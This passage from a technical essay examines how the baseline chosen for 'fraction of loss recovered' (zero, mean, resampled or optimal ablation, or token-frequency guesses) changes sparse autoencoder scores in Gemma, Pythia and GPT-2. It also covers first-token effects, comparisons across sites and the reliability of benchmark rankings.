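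This reasoning does not apply to the Pythia models, whose biases can turn a zero vector into a nonzero one. A uniform prediction over Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8 nats. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues zeroed the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B after layer 20, the loss was slightly lower, at 10.46, plausibly because the biases shift the prediction toward common tokens.

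### Did the first token escape the ablation?

In Gemma-7B, setting the residual stream to zero at every position should give a loss of 12.45 nats, but the measured losses at the three earlier layers are 16.15, 30.36 and 19.59. Nonzero activations must therefore have reached the later layers. They most likely came from the first position in each text, which normally holds a token marking the start. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not describe how they treated this token, so the explanation below is inferred from their numbers.

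Suppose the first position keeps its original activation and all later positions become zero. In the next attention module, the later positions have zero queries, so each attends equally to itself and every earlier position. Only the first position has a nonzero value vector, so each later position receives a small multiple of that vector. The 500th position, for example, receives one five-hundredth of it.

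RMSNorm then cancels most of the effect of that division by rescaling its input to a standard size, so the MLP gets nearly the same full-sized vector at every later position. No such input occurred in training. If every text begins with the same start token, the vector is also the same for every text, because no earlier token can affect the start token. The remaining layers would then produce almost the same prediction at every later position of every text. If that prediction is confident, it will nearly always be wrong, and the loss can rise far above that of a uniform guess.

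This account must also fit the exactness with which layer 27 matches the uniform guess. No attention module follows layer 27, so an intact first position could affect only its own prediction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used texts of 1,024 tokens. If the model had a loss of 9 nats at the first position and guessed uniformly at the rest, the average would be about 12.450 instead of 12.4534. The first position must therefore have kept its activation without counting toward the average loss.

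Later work by some of the same researchers makes this combination plausible. Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens both when training their autoencoders and when averaging their measurements. They do not specify whether they replaced the activations at those positions during the splice. An autoencoder that was never trained on the start token would probably reconstruct its activation badly, which is a good reason not to replace it.

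The start token can also be very different from all the others. The enormous activations described earlier often occur at only a few positions, and attention heads direct much of their attention there. Delisle and Tan found that in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one direction holds 97 percent of the variance in the activations. When they excluded the first position, the figure fell to 3 percent. In such a model, a bad reconstruction of a single token could disturb the predictions at every later one, and the spliced loss would mostly reflect that one failure. (The first position is not always responsible. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction still held 99.7 percent of the variance after they excluded it.)

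Some other explanations for the Gemma figures can be ruled out. For example, if the evaluation code had added a constant vector back after the ablation, the loss at layer 27 would not have matched that of a uniform guess. But other special tokens that kept their activations, such as markers between documents, could have had much the same effect as the start token.

Some code zeroes the first token's activations too. The function in AI Safety Foundation's *Zero ablate hook*, part of an open-source library for sparse autoencoders, replaces all the activations with zeros. The example in its documentation turns two rows of three ones into two rows of three zeros. Without further adjustment, applying this function to the residual stream of Gemma-7B should give a baseline loss of 12.4534 nats at every layer.

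Whether the ablation zeroes the first position has a large effect on the score. If the inference is right, that one token in 1,024 accounts for the difference between a baseline of 12.45 nats and one of 30.36 at layer 13. With zeros at every position and the same spliced loss, the autoencoder with 5.4 active latents would score 95.2 percent instead of 98.3, which is almost three times as far from a perfect score. The score could be even lower, because code that zeroes the first position would probably also replace it with a reconstruction during the splice, which could raise the spliced loss.

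## Does mean ablation or another baseline give a fairer score?

A baseline should show how well the model predicts text without the information in the activation. Zeros are a doubtful substitute for missing information because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Activations vary around an average that can be far from zero, and later layers learned to work with inputs near that average. Zero ablation removes the average as well as the variation that depends on the text. An autoencoder can restore the average through its decoder bias, without any active latents, and this raises its score.

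One autoencoder in the Gemma-7B tables of Rajamanoharan and colleagues outputs little more than its decoder bias. It reconstructs the MLP output of layer 6 with an average of 0.2 active latents per token, so at least four tokens in five have no active latents and their reconstruction is exactly the bias. Splicing in this autoencoder gives a loss of 2.6774 nats, compared with 2.5426 for the clean model and 2.7764 for zero ablation, so its fraction of loss recovered is 42 percent.

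This autoencoder should score close to zero against mean ablation. Training minimizes squared error, and the mean activation is the constant with the lowest squared error, so the autoencoder's decoder bias is probably near the mean. The tables contain no mean-ablation losses, but 2.6774 nats is a reasonable estimate for this site, and the last column below uses it as the baseline loss.

| L0 | Spliced loss (nats) | Score against zero ablation | Score against the near-constant output |
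|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6774 | 42% | 0% (by definition) |
| 14.9 | 2.6651 | 48% | 9% |
| 7.6 | 2.6371 | 60% | 30% |
| 17.1 | 2.6002 | 75% | 57% |
| 106.0 (gated) | 2.5644 | 91% | 84% |

The autoencoder with 14.9 active latents barely improves on replacing the activations with a constant, although it recovers about half of the loss when measured against zero ablation. Only 3 percent of its latents ever become active.

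### Mean ablation

Mean ablation gives a score of 0 to an autoencoder that always outputs the mean, which reflects what activations are like in general but carries no information about the current text. Brzozowski and Chung already use the mean as the baseline for one of their two accuracy measures, explained variance, but they use zeros for the other, recovered cross-entropy. The same autoencoder would therefore score 0 on explained variance but could score well above 0 on recovered cross-entropy.

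Converting between the two baselines takes one extra number, the score *c* that the mean itself gets against zero ablation:

$$c = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{mean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}} \qquad\qquad \text{score}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{zero}} - c}{1 - c}$$

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) lists both scores for ten residual-stream autoencoders, five of which appear here:

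| Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Score against zero ablation | Score against mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 768 | 35.2 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 6,144 | 43.8 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 98,304 | 43.9 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 43.4 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 32,768 | 41.5 | 98.5% | 98.2% |

In GPT-2, switching from zero ablation to mean ablation as the baseline increases each autoencoder's distance from 100 percent by about half. Solving for *c* shows that replacing activations with their mean would score about 32 percent against the zero-ablation baseline. In Gemma 2 2B it would score between 11 and 20 percent, a range that can't be narrowed because the published scores are rounded. Mean ablation therefore raises Gemma's loss by at least 80 percent as much as zero ablation does. Switching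 to the mean, the fairer baseline, lowers the two Gemma scores by only 0.3 points.

The choice can matter much more when researchers ablate single components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the parts one task needs. The researchers had to keep more parts when they zeroed the rest than when they set it to its mean. A blog post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, reports that in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the output of one attention head reduced a particular latent's activation by 57 percent, while replacing it with its mean increased the latent's activation by 7 percent. The effect sizes come from a single run, but the reversal also appeared with two other training seeds.

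Anyone who reports a mean-ablation score has to specify which mean they used, starting with the dataset it was computed on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* points out that a mean passes on whatever the texts in its dataset have in common. A mean over Python files, for example, would give the later layers the information that the text is Python. This would lower the baseline loss on Python text, which would lower every autoencoder's score.

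The second choice is between one mean for all positions and a separate mean for each. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used separate means, computed from 20,000 prompts. Only the longest prompts reach the later positions, and if a single prompt is the longest, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own activation, which identifies the prompt completely. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. For scoring autoencoders, one pooled mean seems the better match, because a decoder bias is also the same at every position. Separate means would give the baseline information about position that the autoencoder has to use latents to represent.

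The third choice is what to do with the first token. Li and Janson left its activation alone in their zero ablation. This is reasonable, because the activation is the same for every input and so carries no information about the text, and attention heads often attend to the first token when nothing else in the text is relevant. But how the token is treated may account for 18 nats of the zero-ablation loss at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which treatment was used.

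### Resampling ablation

In *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood Research raises three objections that apply to zeros and means alike.

1. Both can give the model an activation unlike any it normally encounters. The mean of points on a ring, for example, lies in the empty middle.
2. Their effect on performance is unpredictable. Suppose a model that estimates a quantity happens to give larger answers when one module sits at its mean. On data where the model usually guesses too high, mean ablation makes an irrelevant module look important. On data where it guesses too low, the same ablation improves performance.
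3. They remove variation that the model may depend on. Redwood imagines a model in which a backup module takes over whenever another module is switched off. Zeroing the main module triggers the backup, so the main module looks useless even though the model normally relies on it.

Redwood prefers to replace the activation with one from another randomly chosen input, so the replacement is a real activation with normal variation. The activations for a text's positions could all come from one other text or each from a different one, and *Causal scrubbing* treats both as reasonable experiments that test slightly different claims. Texts also differ in length. After trying other arrangements, Li and Janson matched activations by position and left-padded texts that were too short.

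When the residual stream is resampled from one other text, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received for that text, so the model predicts that text's next token. The activations are ordinary, which answers the first objection. But the evaluation compares these predictions with the original text, which amounts to shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. The baseline loss is therefore Redwood's randomized loss, which is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess with no information.

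Replacing an activation with one from a randomly chosen input can produce a much higher loss than giving the model no information. Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common inputs and gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent each time. With no information, it should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. With an activation from a randomly chosen input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 99 percent half the time, and its average loss is 2.31 nats. In a similar example from Li and Janson, the model gives the right answer a probability of 100 percent, so inserting the other input's activation makes the loss infinite. Against an infinite baseline, every autoencoder with a finite spliced loss would score 100 percent.

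Li and Janson use this example to separate two kinds of harm. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the input. "Spoofing" is the harm done when the replacement adds false information, which can make the input look like a different one or give the model a combination it has never encountered. A baseline for autoencoders should contain deletion and as little spoofing as possible, because spoofing raises the baseline loss, and therefore the score, even though the reconstruction is no better. By this standard resampling is a poor choice, because it always inserts specific information about the wrong text.

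### The best constant replacement

Li and Janson propose "optimal ablation", which replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss}(x, a)\big]$$

Let loss(*x*, *a*) be the model's loss on input *x* when the constant *a* replaces the activation, and let *g*(*a*) be the average of this loss over inputs. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the constant that minimizes *g*. Zero ablation and mean ablation each use one constant, so the loss for each is a single value of *g*. Resampling picks its replacement at random, so its loss is an average of many values of *g*, which can't be lower than the smallest value.

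Any loss above this minimum comes from spoofing, because the best constant conveys no more about the input than the other replacements do. Li and Janson tested all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model has to name John as the recipient. For the median component, ablating with the best constant changed the model's predictions 11 percent as much as using zeros, 18 percent as much as using a resampled activation, and 33 percent as much as using the mean. Spoofing therefore caused most of the change under the usual methods, at least for single components on this narrow task.

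The mean does so badly because most of a transformer is nonlinear. If everything after the activation were linear and we measured harm by squared error, the mean would be the best constant replacement for the activation. Li and Janson note that it can be an arbitrarily poor replacement in a real model.

If the baseline is the constant vector that gives the lowest loss, any autoencoder that always outputs the same vector scores 0 or below, as long as replacing the activation with the baseline raises the loss. All credit therefore has to come from the part of the reconstruction that changes with the text. A baseline of zeros doesn't guarantee this.

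Redwood's example of the backup module is harder to settle. Optimal ablation may also trigger the backup, or find a constant that lets the rest of the model compensate. Li and Janson accept that their method can bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for a task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many of these. Redwood wants to know whether the model uses a component's output, and a backup interferes with that test. A baseline should instead show how well the model can do without the information, so if a backup can supply most of it, the baseline loss should be low.

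The best constant also takes more work to find because it has no formula. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the search stops early, the baseline loss is too high, which slightly inflates every score. Their search also minimizes the distance from the model's original predictions, but the fraction of loss recovered would need a constant that minimizes cross-entropy on the text. A report would need to state the objective as well as the dataset, the positions and the treatment of the first token.

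### Guesses that do not use the model

Two other baselines need no ablation. The uniform guess uses only the list of tokens and gives each one the same probability. The token-frequency guess gives each token a probability equal to its share of the text, regardless of what came before. If four tokens make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of a text, the uniform guess has a loss of 1.39 nats and the token-frequency guess has a loss of 1.21 nats. The token-frequency guess requires a tokenizer and a corpus in which to count tokens.

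These guesses make sense as baselines only at the residual stream. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B adds only 0.045 nats to the loss. With a uniform guess as the baseline, zeroing that output would score 99.5 percent, and any autoencoder that did less harm than zeroing would score higher.

At the residual stream, however, the token-frequency guess sets a limit on all the other baselines. If the same constant replaces the residual stream at every position, nothing about the text reaches the later layers, and the model's predictions can't depend on it. Among predictions that ignore the text, the one with the lowest average loss gives each token its actual frequency. Zeros, the mean, a resampled text and even the best constant therefore all have a loss at least as high as the token-frequency guess. (A separate constant for each position could do very slightly better, since some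 tokens are more common at the start of a text.)

The gated autoencoder with 5.4 active latents at layer 13 illustrates this limit. Its spliced loss is 3.0149 nats. The table lists its scores under three baselines, alongside those of the gated autoencoder with 62.6 active latents at the same layer. The token-frequency loss of 7.5 nats is assumed, not measured.

| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Gap to clean loss (nats) | Score with 5.4 active latents | Score with 62.6 active latents |
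|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, as measured | 30.3588 | 27.82 | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Uniform guess | 12.4534 | 9.91 | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Token-frequency guess (assumed) | 7.5 | 4.96 | 90.5% | 98.7% |

The assumed token-frequency loss has little effect on the score. The first autoencoder would score 89.4 percent with a loss of 7 nats and 91.3 percent with 8 nats.

The better baselines widen the gap between the two autoencoders' scores from 1.5 points to about 8. But the first autoencoder raises perplexity by 60 percent and still scores about 90 percent against the strictest baseline that ignores the text. It would score 50 percent only if the baseline loss were 3.49 nats, a perplexity of about 33. No guess that ignores the text comes near that, so the baseline would have to be a working language model.

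### Scores above 100 percent

All six autoencoders that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list for the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B score above 100 percent. Two of them have an L0 that rounds to 0.0, so their output is almost constant, but they score about 121 percent. Zero ablation at this site raises the loss from 2.5426 to 3.0819 nats, while these two autoencoders lower it to about 2.43.

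Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data. This attention module plausibly adjusts predictions to suit the training data, which makes them worse on other text. A constant output removes that adjustment. The score of 121 percent would then come from failing to reproduce what the module does.

Mean ablation removes this reward, but it also lowers the loss here, so the gap between baseline and clean loss becomes negative. Suppose the mean-ablation loss is 2.4291 nats, the loss with one of the near-constant autoencoders. The autoencoder with 9.7 active latents, which has the lowest loss of the six at 2.3971, would then score −28 percent. A gated one with 6.6 active latents and a loss of 2.5406, almost the same as the clean model's, would score 98 percent. This ranking is defensible if the goal is to reproduce the model's behavior,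 including its harmful adjustments, but it would confuse anyone who reads the score as a measure of damage prevented. The best constant would have the same problem, since its loss is at least as low as the mean's. Evaluating on text closer to Gemma's training data would address the cause.

### Is it worth giving up zeros?

The usual defense of zero ablation is that it is simple and keeps new results comparable with old ones. Mendoza-Smith describes the baseline in one sentence, as replacing the activation with an all-zero vector. This requires no training and no dataset to average over. The SAEBench benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues also uses zero ablation, so results from a paper that uses another baseline are harder to compare with SAEBench's.

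Zero ablation is not quite as simple as it seems, because much may depend on the first token. Comparability is a better reason to keep reporting the zero-ablation score, but it doesn't rule out reporting another score as well. Measuring the mean-ablation loss takes one more evaluation run per site, and the result can be reused for every autoencoder at that site.

How much a second baseline helps depends on the site. At an MLP or attention output, the rest of the model keeps working during the ablation, so the best constant gives a meaningful zero point, and even the mean would expose an autoencoder like the one with 0.2 active latents. However, the gap between the ablated and original loss can still be small, and a better baseline shrinks it further, so the score can vary widely with the choice of evaluation text.

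In the residual stream, the token-frequency guess has one clear advantage over zeros because its loss is the same at every layer. With the assumed loss of 7.5 nats, one point of the score equals 0.05 nats, or a 5 percent rise in perplexity, anywhere in Gemma-7B's residual stream. An autoencoder could no longer score higher than another just because zeros do more damage at its layer. But most of the scale would still cover models that predict text far too badly to be useful, and most autoencoders would still score close together near the top.

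## When does the baseline change which autoencoder looks better?

For two autoencoders at the same site, the baseline almost never changes which one scores higher. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the score to compare two designs site by site, so a poor baseline inflates their percentages without affecting their main result. The proof takes two lines. Let $D$ be an autoencoder's delta loss, $G$ the gap between baseline and clean loss, and $S = 1 - D/G$ the score. Then for autoencoders A and B,

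$$S_A - S_B = \left(1 - \frac{D_A}{G}\right) - \left(1 - \frac{D_B}{G}\right) = \frac{D_B - D_A}{G}$$

$$\text{so if } G > 0, \quad S_A > S_B \text{ exactly when } D_A < D_B.$$

The gap between the baseline loss and the original loss depends on the model, the site and the text, but not on the autoencoder, so it is the same for A and B. Changing the baseline changes the size of the differences between scores but not their order.

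Changing the baseline also preserves ties, which matters because researchers often compare how many active latents two designs need for the same accuracy. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a standard autoencoder with 27.8 active latents gives a spliced loss of 3.0281 nats, and a gated one with 12.3 gives 3.0293. They score 97.15 and 97.14 percent against zero ablation and would score nearly the same as each other against any other sensible baseline. The finding that the gated design needs less than half as many active latents here therefore does not depend on using zero ablation.

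The proof holds only if the gap is positive. Mean ablation lowers the loss at the attention output of layer 27, which makes the gap negative, so using it as the baseline there would reverse the ranking.

It also covers only the order of the scores, not their ratios. Mendoza-Smith's compressed autoencoder for Qwen2.5-3B "retains" 84 percent of the full-sized one's score, with a gap of 13.69 nats between the baseline loss and the model's original loss. If the baseline loss were 8 nats instead of 15.98, the compressed autoencoder's score would fall to 59 percent and the full-sized one's to 96 percent, so the compressed one would retain only 61 percent. The ratio of their delta losses would still be about ten to one.

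Two papers can also report inconsistent scores for the same site if they measure the baseline differently. Suppose one laboratory leaves the first token alone during zero ablation at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, and another zeroes it. The first would measure a gap of 27.8 nats and the second a gap of 9.9. An autoencoder that raises the loss by 0.90 nats would score 96.8 percent in the first laboratory's paper, while one that raises it by 0.47 nats would score 95.2 percent in the second's. A reader comparing these scores would pick the first autoencoder, even though it raises the loss more.

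### Across sites and layers

When two autoencoders sit at different sites, each has its own gap, and the proof no longer applies. The one with the higher score is the one with the smaller ratio of delta loss to gap, which may not be the one that does less damage. The tables of Rajamanoharan and colleagues contain clear reversals:

| Site in Gemma-7B | Design | L0 | Delta loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Score |
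|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | Gated | 5.4 | 0.472 | 60% | 98.3% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | Gated | 36.0 | 0.011 | 1% | 76.4% |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | Standard | 14.3 | 0.900 | 146% | 96.8% |
| Residual stream, layer 6 | Standard | 40.0 | 0.614 | 85% | 95.5% |
| Residual stream, layer 6 | Gated | 2.2 | 0.606 | 83% | 95.6% |

The gated residual-stream autoencoder at layer 13 raises the loss 44 times as much as the MLP autoencoder at the same layer, but scores 22 points higher. The reversal between layers 13 and 6 is smaller but easier to overlook, because the autoencoders being compared reconstruct the same kind of activation. The standard autoencoder at layer 13 raises the loss by about 0.29 nats more than either of the two at layer 6, but still scores higher than both.

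The ratio of the gaps limits how much more damage the higher-scoring autoencoder can do. In the residual stream, the gap at layer 13 is 2.04 times the gap at layer 6, so an autoencoder at layer 13 can do about twice as much damage as one at layer 6 before it scores lower. Between the residual stream and the MLP output at layer 13, the limit is a factor of 615.

The same losses show what one percentage point is worth, in nats, at each site:

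| Site | Layer 6 | Layer 13 | Layer 20 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.136 | 0.278 | 0.170 | 0.099 |
| MLP output | 0.0023 | 0.00045 | 0.0015 | 0.236 |
| Attention output | 0.0019 | 0.00014 | 0.0003 | 0.0054 |

One percentage point of loss recovered at layer 13 of the residual stream represents almost 2,000 times as much loss as one point at the attention output of the same layer. Sites of the same kind can differ nearly as widely. One gated autoencoder at the MLP output of layer 27 scores 99.1 percent but raises the loss by 0.220 nats, while one at the MLP output of layer 20 scores 93.3 percent and raises it by 0.010 nats.

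When a percentage point corresponds to very little loss, small changes in loss produce large changes in score. At the attention output of layer 13, a gated autoencoder with 13.2 active latents scores 76.6 percent, and one with 28.1 scores 63.8 percent. This 13-point drop corresponds to only 0.0018 nats. In the residual stream at the same layer, 0.0018 nats would change the score by less than a hundredth of a point.

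### Averages over layers and models

Papers that test many sites may want to summarize them in one average score. For $n$ sites the average is

$$\bar{S} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D_i}{G_i}$$

Each nat of damage therefore counts in inverse proportion to the gap at its site. A nat at the MLP output of layer 13 counts 615 times as much as a nat in the residual stream there. An average over only the residual-stream layers also weights damage unevenly, since a nat at layer 27 counts 2.8 times as much as one at layer 13.

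The weighting can reverse a comparison. Take two pairs of gated autoencoders from Gemma-7B's layer 13, each with one autoencoder for the residual stream and one for the MLP output:

| Pair | Residual-stream score | MLP score | Average score | Average delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 and 69.7 active latents | 98.3% | 82.2% | 90.2% | 0.240 |
| 62.6 and 36.0 active latents | 99.8% | 76.4% | 88.1% | 0.038 |

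The first pair has the higher average score even though it increases the loss six times as much. Its MLP autoencoder is better by only 0.0027 nats, but that affects the average more than its residual-stream autoencoder being worse by 0.41 nats.

Averaging the delta losses would avoid this reversal but create a different imbalance, because the residual stream would almost entirely determine the average. A design could reconstruct every MLP output at layer 13 badly without visibly changing it. No single weighting suits every purpose, and any average discards information contained in the figures for each site.

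An average over models has the same problem, because the gap also varies between models. In Pythia-2.8B, one point equals 0.259 nats at layer 28 of the residual stream and 0.085 nats at layer 20. Delta losses can't simply replace the scores in an average over models, because a nat per token isn't comparable across tokenizers.

The score is not meaningful for some models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A model with random weights predicts text very badly with either its original activations or reconstructions, so zero ablation may barely raise its loss. The score divides by that increase, so it can take almost any value. Heap and colleagues conclude that the score makes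 sense only for the trained models. Explained variance is well defined for both, but it was often similar for the two, so it could not replace the score as evidence that an autoencoder had captured something the model learned.

### Damage relative to what a site contributes

Despite the complaint about comparisons between sites, the fraction of loss recovered is useful to a researcher who wants to understand one MLP, because it measures how much of that MLP's contribution the autoencoder preserves, and the raw delta loss doesn't. The MLP autoencoder that scores 76.4 percent raises the loss by only 0.011 nats, but it fails to preserve almost a quarter of the MLP's measured contribution, which is a serious problem for anyone studying that component.

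Ranking autoencoders by delta loss alone would also produce absurd results. Replacing the MLP output at layer 13 with zeros raises the loss less than splicing in 15 of the 16 residual-stream autoencoders that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list for that layer. An "autoencoder" that always outputs zeros in place of the MLP output would therefore rank above those 15, even though it preserves none of that output.

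Choosing where to splice an autoencoder into a working model therefore requires the delta loss, while the score is more useful for studying how a particular component works.

This reply is much weaker for the residual stream. The 27.8-nat gap at layer 13 includes the loss added by the zero-ablated model's confident wrong predictions, and that added loss doesn't reflect anything useful the layer contributed. So a score of 98.3 percent there can't be read as the share of the layer's work that the autoencoder preserves.

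### How reliable is a ranking at one site?

Even when every baseline ranks the autoencoders in the same order, the ranking is only useful if it is repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether rankings are repeatable for the measures in SAEBench, the public benchmark that includes the zero-ablation score. Chanin is a co-author of SAEBench.

The harder of two tests used four variants of the Matryoshka design, which trains nested portions of the dictionary so that each can reconstruct the activation alone. The variants used one, two, three or four portions, with sizes drawn at random at each training step. Chanin trained each variant from three random starting points, for 12 runs, on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each run used 300 million tokens and produced an autoencoder with 32,768 latents. Nine snapshots from each run, taken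 after a warm-up, gave 108 values for every measure.

Chanin then split the variation in each measure into differences between variants, differences between runs of the same variant, and changes between snapshots of the same run. If a measure separates the variants well, differences between variants should make up a large share of its variation. In simulations with pure noise, that share exceeded 20 percent in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 20 percent as the threshold for a reliable signal.

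Only 7 of 34 measures passed. The paper describes four of them as "core reconstruction metrics", which might suggest that the spliced loss was among them, but it was not:

| Measure | Share of variation due to the variant | Agreement between runs on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of latents that ever become active | 78% | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 40% | 1.00 |
| Explained variance | 39% | 1.00 |
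| Squared error | 39% | 1.00 |
| Spliced cross-entropy loss | 16% | 0.73 |
| KL divergence | 12% | 0.87 |

The last column is an average rank correlation, which is 1 when every set of runs puts the four variants in the same order and averages about 0 for random orders. KL divergence measures how far the spliced model's predictions are from the original model's. Of the other three measures that passed, two test how well concepts can be predicted from one latent or from five, and the third tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others.

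One of the four "reconstruction" measures, the fraction of active latents, doesn't measure reconstruction. Two others, explained variance and squared error, must rank the autoencoders at a site identically by the same two-line proof, because explained variance is squared error rescaled by a variance those autoencoders share. The total of 34 measures also overstates the number of distinct tests, since 14 of them are different settings of two tests, both of which Chanin recommends avoiding.

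A different baseline could not have lifted the spliced loss over the threshold. With the text and site fixed, changing the baseline multiplies every difference between scores by the same constant, so all three parts of the variation change in proportion. The share due to the variant would stay at 16 percent for the raw loss and for the score against zeros or any other fixed baseline.

But 16 percent is not a clear failure, because noise alone produced a share above 10 percent in only about 2 percent of the simulations. Chanin also notes that the variation between snapshots includes real improvement during training, which lowers the share for any measure that improves. The rank correlation of 0.73 suggests the loss carries some information about small differences, though three runs per variant are too few to say how much. A single comparison between two similar autoencoders could easily rank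 them in the wrong order.

The spliced loss was much better at telling apart autoencoders that differ more. This easier test compared the Matryoshka design with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens. Chanin trained each design for 1.5 billion tokens, once with an average of 50 active latents and once with 100. For the loss, the spread between the four autoencoders was 8.4 times the random variation between snapshots. The ratio was 10.4 for KL divergence and 14.2 for squared error. Each autoencoder came from a single run, so the test could not measure the effect of the random starting point. Still, a ranking by loss at one site is probably repeatable when designs differ this much.

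A ranking can be repeatable and still be based on the wrong property. In the harder test, the variant with one random portion per step scored best on squared error, explained variance and KL divergence in all three sets of runs. The variant with two scored best at predicting concepts from five latents, also in all three. This fits the earlier SAEBench result that the Matryoshka design trades some accuracy for keeping concepts separate. The rankings from the audit's informative measures correlated only moderately for the very different autoencoders (0.44 on average) and hardly at all for the similar ones (0.08).

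### Autoencoders with random parts

A high score might also come from the size of the dictionary rather than from learning the right directions. To test this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. One version froze the decoder, so every latent had a random direction. Another froze the encoder's weights, so random projections largely determined when each latent became active. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at least 0.8.

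They trained these versions and ordinary autoencoders, each with 73,728 latents, on 500 million tokens, using the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as the SAEBench audit. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs. The third column is calculated from the second.

| Version | Explained variance | Unexplained variance, relative to fully trained | Accuracy in predicting concepts from one latent | Score for editing facts |
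|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 1.0 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 1.5 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 2.9 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 3.5 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also spliced the autoencoders into the model and reported that freezing parts of them only modestly worsened the loss and the KL divergence. They conclude that good results on the usual measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions.

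Their figures for explained variance support a more qualified conclusion. The soft-frozen autoencoder's 0.785 looks close to the fully trained autoencoder's 0.852, but it leaves 45 percent more variance unexplained. The frozen decoder's random directions were drawn to match the overall pattern of the activations, yet it leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the fully trained autoencoder. With directions drawn uniformly at random, explained variance fell to 0.430. Training the directions therefore substantially improves reconstruction. As with loss recovered, the improvement is easier to see in the shortfall from a perfect score than in the score itself.

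The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still move a latent a long way toward a useful direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given direction has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within any latent's permitted range, but this covers only similarities of at least 0.8, so it doesn't rule out 0.6. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, while the score for editing facts fell only to 0.681.

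A frozen autoencoder could also serve as a baseline. On explained variance, the fully trained autoencoder removes 66 percent of the error left by the frozen decoder and 31 percent of the error left by the soft-frozen one. These percentages measure the improvement from training the directions, which a comparison with zeros can't show. The same calculation would work for delta loss, but it would preserve rankings only among autoencoders that share one frozen baseline. If researchers trained a new frozen autoencoder for every value of L0, the denominator would change with L0 and the rankings could change too.

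Artificial data, where the true directions are known, provides more direct evidence against relying on these rankings. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. They trained four designs with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, so they would have tied in a ranking by reconstruction. But TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent. There was no language model to splice the reconstructions into, so the experiment does not show whether loss would have separated the four designs any better.

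## What do the loss increase in nats and the KL divergence show instead?

The delta loss needs no baseline, so a paper that reports it doesn't have to choose a replacement activation. It also has the same direct meaning at every site, because the exponential of the delta loss, Δ, is the factor by which the splice multiplies perplexity:

$$\frac{\text{spliced perplexity}}{\text{clean perplexity}} = e^{\Delta}$$

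A delta loss of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by 1 percent, and one of 0.69 nats doubles it. For values below about 0.1, multiplying the delta loss by 100 gives roughly the percentage rise in perplexity.

The delta loss also measures how much more storage text would need if the model were used to compress it. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so dividing the delta loss by ln 2 gives the extra bits per token. A delta loss of 0.36 nats means about half a bit more per token.

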